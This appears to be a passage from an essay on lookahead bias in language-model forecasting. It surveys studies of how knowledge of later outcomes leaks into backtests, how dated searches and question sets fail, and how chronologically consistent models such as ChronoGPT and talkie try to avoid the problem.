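Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, sought to detect leakage with certainty by looking for correct answers that nobody could have given at the time. They took 1,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave the opening of each call to Llama 2, a Meta model whose training text ran into 2022, and told it to predict the company's risks for 2020 using only information up to the call. The name "COVID-19" did not yet exist,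 but it appeared in 6.8 per cent of the answers, and in 12.2 per cent when they left out the instruction to use only information up to the call.

Deleting those answers would not have solved the problem. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0 per cent of the answers about 2020, compared with 2.2 per cent when the model predicted risks for 2019 from calls a year earlier. When the search also included "supply chain", the figures were 26.6 and 19.7 per cent. A reader could not tell whether a single forecast of supply-chain trouble came from the call or from the model's knowledge of the later shortages.

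Sarkar and Vafa also gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 elections to the US House of Representatives. It picked the winner 70 to 80 per cent of the time even when the margin was 2 per cent or less, although researchers commonly treat such close results as unpredictable. The biographies came from a website that editors keep updating, so some of the hints about the winner may have come from the biographies rather than from the model's training.

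Hiding names does not reliably stop a model from recognising the subject of a text. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from an earnings call, GPT-4 still identified the company 70 per cent of the time. A date can be enough for a model to recall an outcome. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gives an example in which a model was asked only whether Kodak's share price rose or fell on 29 July 2020, and it gave "up" a probability of about 99.99 per cent.

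### Telling a model to ignore what came later

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer 477 questions from forecasting tournaments using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions came before every model's training cut-off, the date its training text ends, and the other 276 came after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups, provided the questions were equally hard. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive more coverage.

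Models trained to reason at length referred to later events in only about 1 per cent of their explanations, yet their remaining gap was larger than the other models' (0.086 against 0.064). An instruction can keep later facts out of a model's explanation while those facts still affect its probability. Fischhoff's students had a similar difficulty when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

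Following such an instruction also requires a model to work out which facts came later. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, found that models often failed to select the events that met a stated condition before ordering them. GPT-5 did this perfectly when it had enough computing time to reason. Better dating of events may therefore reduce the obvious leaks, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that the hidden ones would remain.

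### Searches, questions and cut-off dates

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer, and researchers try to limit the search to pages from before a chosen date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed that this can fail. A search limited to pages from January through September 2024 returned one dated 14 January that highlighted the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October to Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors. Someone had presumably updated the page without changing its date.

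Search rankings can leak information about later events even when every page is correctly dated. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limited the results to pages from before 2020, and found that prominent results concerned American politics. The date had no strong link with politics until a crowd attacked the US Capitol in 2021. A search engine that has learned from later readers' behavior can direct a forecaster to the right subject. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody outside the search company can see exactly why a page ranks highly.

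*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) measured leakage in 2,769 forecasts by three models and found a substantial amount both when the models were given ordinary instructions and when their searches were unfiltered. It proposes a program that checks each claim in a model's reasoning against dated evidence and makes the model try again if a claim is too recent. This removes many visible violations, but later information that affects a probability without appearing as a claim is harder to catch.

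A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine that someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher uses the question in 2025 because its answer is already known, the answer must be "no". At least 3.8 per cent of one published set of questions, and 10 per cent of another, allowed this kind of deduction. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions that would have been settled by now whatever the answer.

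Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple programs could correctly answer over 80 per cent of the set's yes-or-no questions by using shortcuts in them. Questions written this way about 2008 would include Lehman Brothers but leave out many banks that people worried about but that survived.

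Researchers can avoid most of these leaks by asking only about events after the model's training cut-off, but the stated date may be wrong. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 responded that it had no record of a meeting that year between the American and Chinese presidents. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. Companies may also add recent facts to the standing instructions that a model receives with every question. The safest limit is the model's release date, provided the company hasn't updated those instructions since.

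### How much leakage adds to a score

A simple way to measure leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison can mislead. They scored five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after the models' cut-offs, so the training text could not have contained the outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. A model has more relevant background about events soon after its cut-off, just as a person who stopped reading the news in June would forecast July better than December.

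This weakens the figure of 52 per cent, because part of that gap may reflect legitimate background knowledge or easier questions. Li and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. The model with the later cut-off scored 0.136 and the other 0.204. But a later cut-off also gives a model more recent background, so the comparison doesn't fully separate hindsight from legitimate knowledge. Neither background knowledge nor easier questions can explain the name "COVID-19" in a forecast from 2019.

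Zhang and Stadie created leakage deliberately. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except that they removed the outcomes of 988 questions from one copy's news-style documents and stated them in the other's. They varied the number of documents about each question from zero to 64. With no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document that gave the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

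They describe the effect with a simple equation:

F = (1 − w)H + wY

H is the forecast the model would give without leakage, Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w is the strength of the leak. The leak multiplies the error by 1 − w, so it multiplies the Brier score, which uses the squared error, by (1 − w)².

Suppose that an honest forecaster in 2006 would have given a banking crisis by 2008 a 2 per cent chance, for a Brier score of 0.96. If the model gives leaked knowledge of the outcome a weight w of 0.3, its forecast rises to 31 per cent and its score falls to 0.47. The partial leak removes about half of the error, and the model seems far-sighted without being certain enough to arouse suspicion.

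The leak therefore raises the score most when the outcome was surprising, as long as the training text covered it well. In the experiment with 64 documents, it improved the score by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and by 0.010 on the easiest. The gain on the hardest questions was the largest, though smaller than the equation predicts. Famous regime changes are surprising and heavily covered, so they are among the worst events for backtesting a language model.

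Zhang and Stadie also looked for leakage in models already in use. They compared GPT-5.5's answers about past events with forecasts that related models had recorded before the outcomes. GPT-5.5's relative score dropped by 0.078 (uncertainty range 0.057 to 0.124) at its cut-off in December 2025. This is good evidence of leakage, though only 60 of the questions came before the cut-off. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had seemed to leak on the simple comparison, but their tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.1.

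### Asking only about the future

Live tests avoid leaked outcomes by asking about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly adds such questions. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, such as those of economic figures or share prices. Scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess and 100 for perfect forecasts.

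In July 2026 the median superforecaster still ranked first overall, with a score of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, whose own model came fourth with 67.7. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, trailed the median superforecaster by a gap that could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap at least this large would arise about 41 per cent of the time if the two were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

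The superforecasters in this comparison last answered questions in 2024, so the institute adjusts for the difficulty of later questions to compare them with newer systems. It accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions about weather, sport and finance reward access to data, and that with many systems being tested, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but both objections are reasonable.

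Live tests can also leak other people's forecasts. On market questions, entrants receive the current market price, which combines the views of many bettors. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 entrants up to 11 August scored worse than this price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. An entrant could therefore have beaten most of the others by copying the price, without any forecasting skill.

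On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. This was a rapid change. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes four quarterly comparisons, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. A team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four, by 20 points in the last. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would not overtake its professionals until mid-2027.

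The Cup did not directly test that projection, because it was an open tournament rather than a match against the professional team. The winner of a large tournament also usually has some luck, though luck is less likely to explain AIs taking three of the top five places, depending on how many of the entrants were AIs. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournament results "more like exhibition results" than strict contests, but describes AI forecasters as close to human performance.

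None of this shows that AI can foresee regime changes, since most tournament questions concern the next few months and anticipating rare breaks barely improves an average Brier score. Suppose that five of 500 questions are about breaks that do occur, and two forecasters differ only on those five. If one gives each break a 2 per cent chance and the other gives each 20 per cent, the second forecaster's average Brier score is better by only 0.003. By comparison, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports a gap of 0.020 between superforecasters and the best AI on market questions in April 2026, so a real ability to anticipate breaks could easily go unnoticed in such an average.

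Lucas's problem, predicting how people will respond to a new policy, requires conditional forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers were preparing a new test.

### Models whose training text stops early

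Forecasting companies also have their systems practise on past events using snapshots of old data. The Hindustan Times describes this as wiping a bot's memory. A snapshot limits what a system can look up but does not change the model's parameters, so hindsight is ruled out only for events after the model's training cut-off. Testing forecasts of events in 2008 therefore requires a model whose training data ends before that year.

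Several groups have built such models, which they call chronologically consistent. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on old Polish text, lists twelve small models with cut-offs from 2011 to 2022, and a series called ChronoGPT with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checked versions of ChronoGPT by asking for the winners of American presidential elections. The version with a 1999 cut-off correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 and got all five later elections wrong. This is expected without leakage, but a weak model could also get them wrong for lack of ability.

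Other models stop much earlier:

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM and a set of 2,344 historical events to test both its general ability and whether its knowledge stopped at its cut-off. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured their model's surprise at short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the words, so less expected descriptions score higher. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language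 model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This measure reflects unfamiliar words as well as unexpected events. A model trained on text up to 1930 would give a low probability to a sentence about a satellite or a computer, even if the sentence described something predictable. In addition, people chose the events knowing which ones had mattered, so the list leaves out wars and inventions that were expected but never came.

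Talkie's answers to direct questions were poor forecasts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. It failed to predict the regime change and mostly projected the world of 1930 onto the years that followed. But many well-informed people in 1930 would also have thought another world war unlikely. To judge the model fairly, researchers would need its probabilities for many possible wars, including those that did not happen.

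Keeping later text out is difficult too. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that the model, talkie, gave the dates of Franklin Roosevelt's first term as president, 1933 to 1937. Later text can get in because old books acquire new introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Training a model to hold a conversation may also introduce later ideas. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers used another language model to judge talkie's answers, and a judge trained on modern text could reward modern assumptions. The version without this training avoids that risk, but it only continues text and is harder to question.

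Even correctly dated text can reflect hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa point out that a collection of old news about companies that survived would make small companies look safer than they were. Libraries may also be more likely to preserve and scan books that later readers found important. Leaving out all doubtful text makes the collection smaller, and old text is already scarce.

### Putting the 2008 question to such a model

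Yudkowsky's case of human intelligence can't be tested with a language model, because there is no text from before humans existed. Testing the Industrial Revolution would require a model trained on text from before about 1700, and much less text survives from then than from the decades before 1913 or 1930. The financial crisis is more practical to test, because there is a version of ChronoGPT for each of the years before it.

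A researcher could take every major economic risk named in a fixed set of reports from 2006, including a collapse of the dollar, and ask the 2006 version of the model how likely each was within three years. She could repeat this with the 2003, 2004 and 2005 versions to see whether the estimated probability of a banking crisis rose. In one set of runs, she could tell the model to use only the frequency of past crises, and in another, to reason from causes. This would roughly test the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, using a forecaster that could not have learned the outcome. She could also run a later version on the same questions and compare the scores to estimate roughly how much leakage improves them.

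If the model gave the crisis a high probability but did not do the same for most other risks, that would be good evidence that the text of 2006 contained useful warnings. It would not show that a reader in 2006 could have picked out those warnings from everything else in print. A low probability would be harder to interpret, because the model may be too weak. The researcher could check this by testing the model on ordinary questions from 2007, and by repeating the experiment with larger models as they become available.

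To limit her own hindsight, she should use the same rule to choose the reports and instructions for every year. Even then, she would have few breaks to study. The yearly versions from 1999 to 2024 cover the financial crisis, the pandemic and the inflation that followed, so she would have about as many cases as Hanson did.
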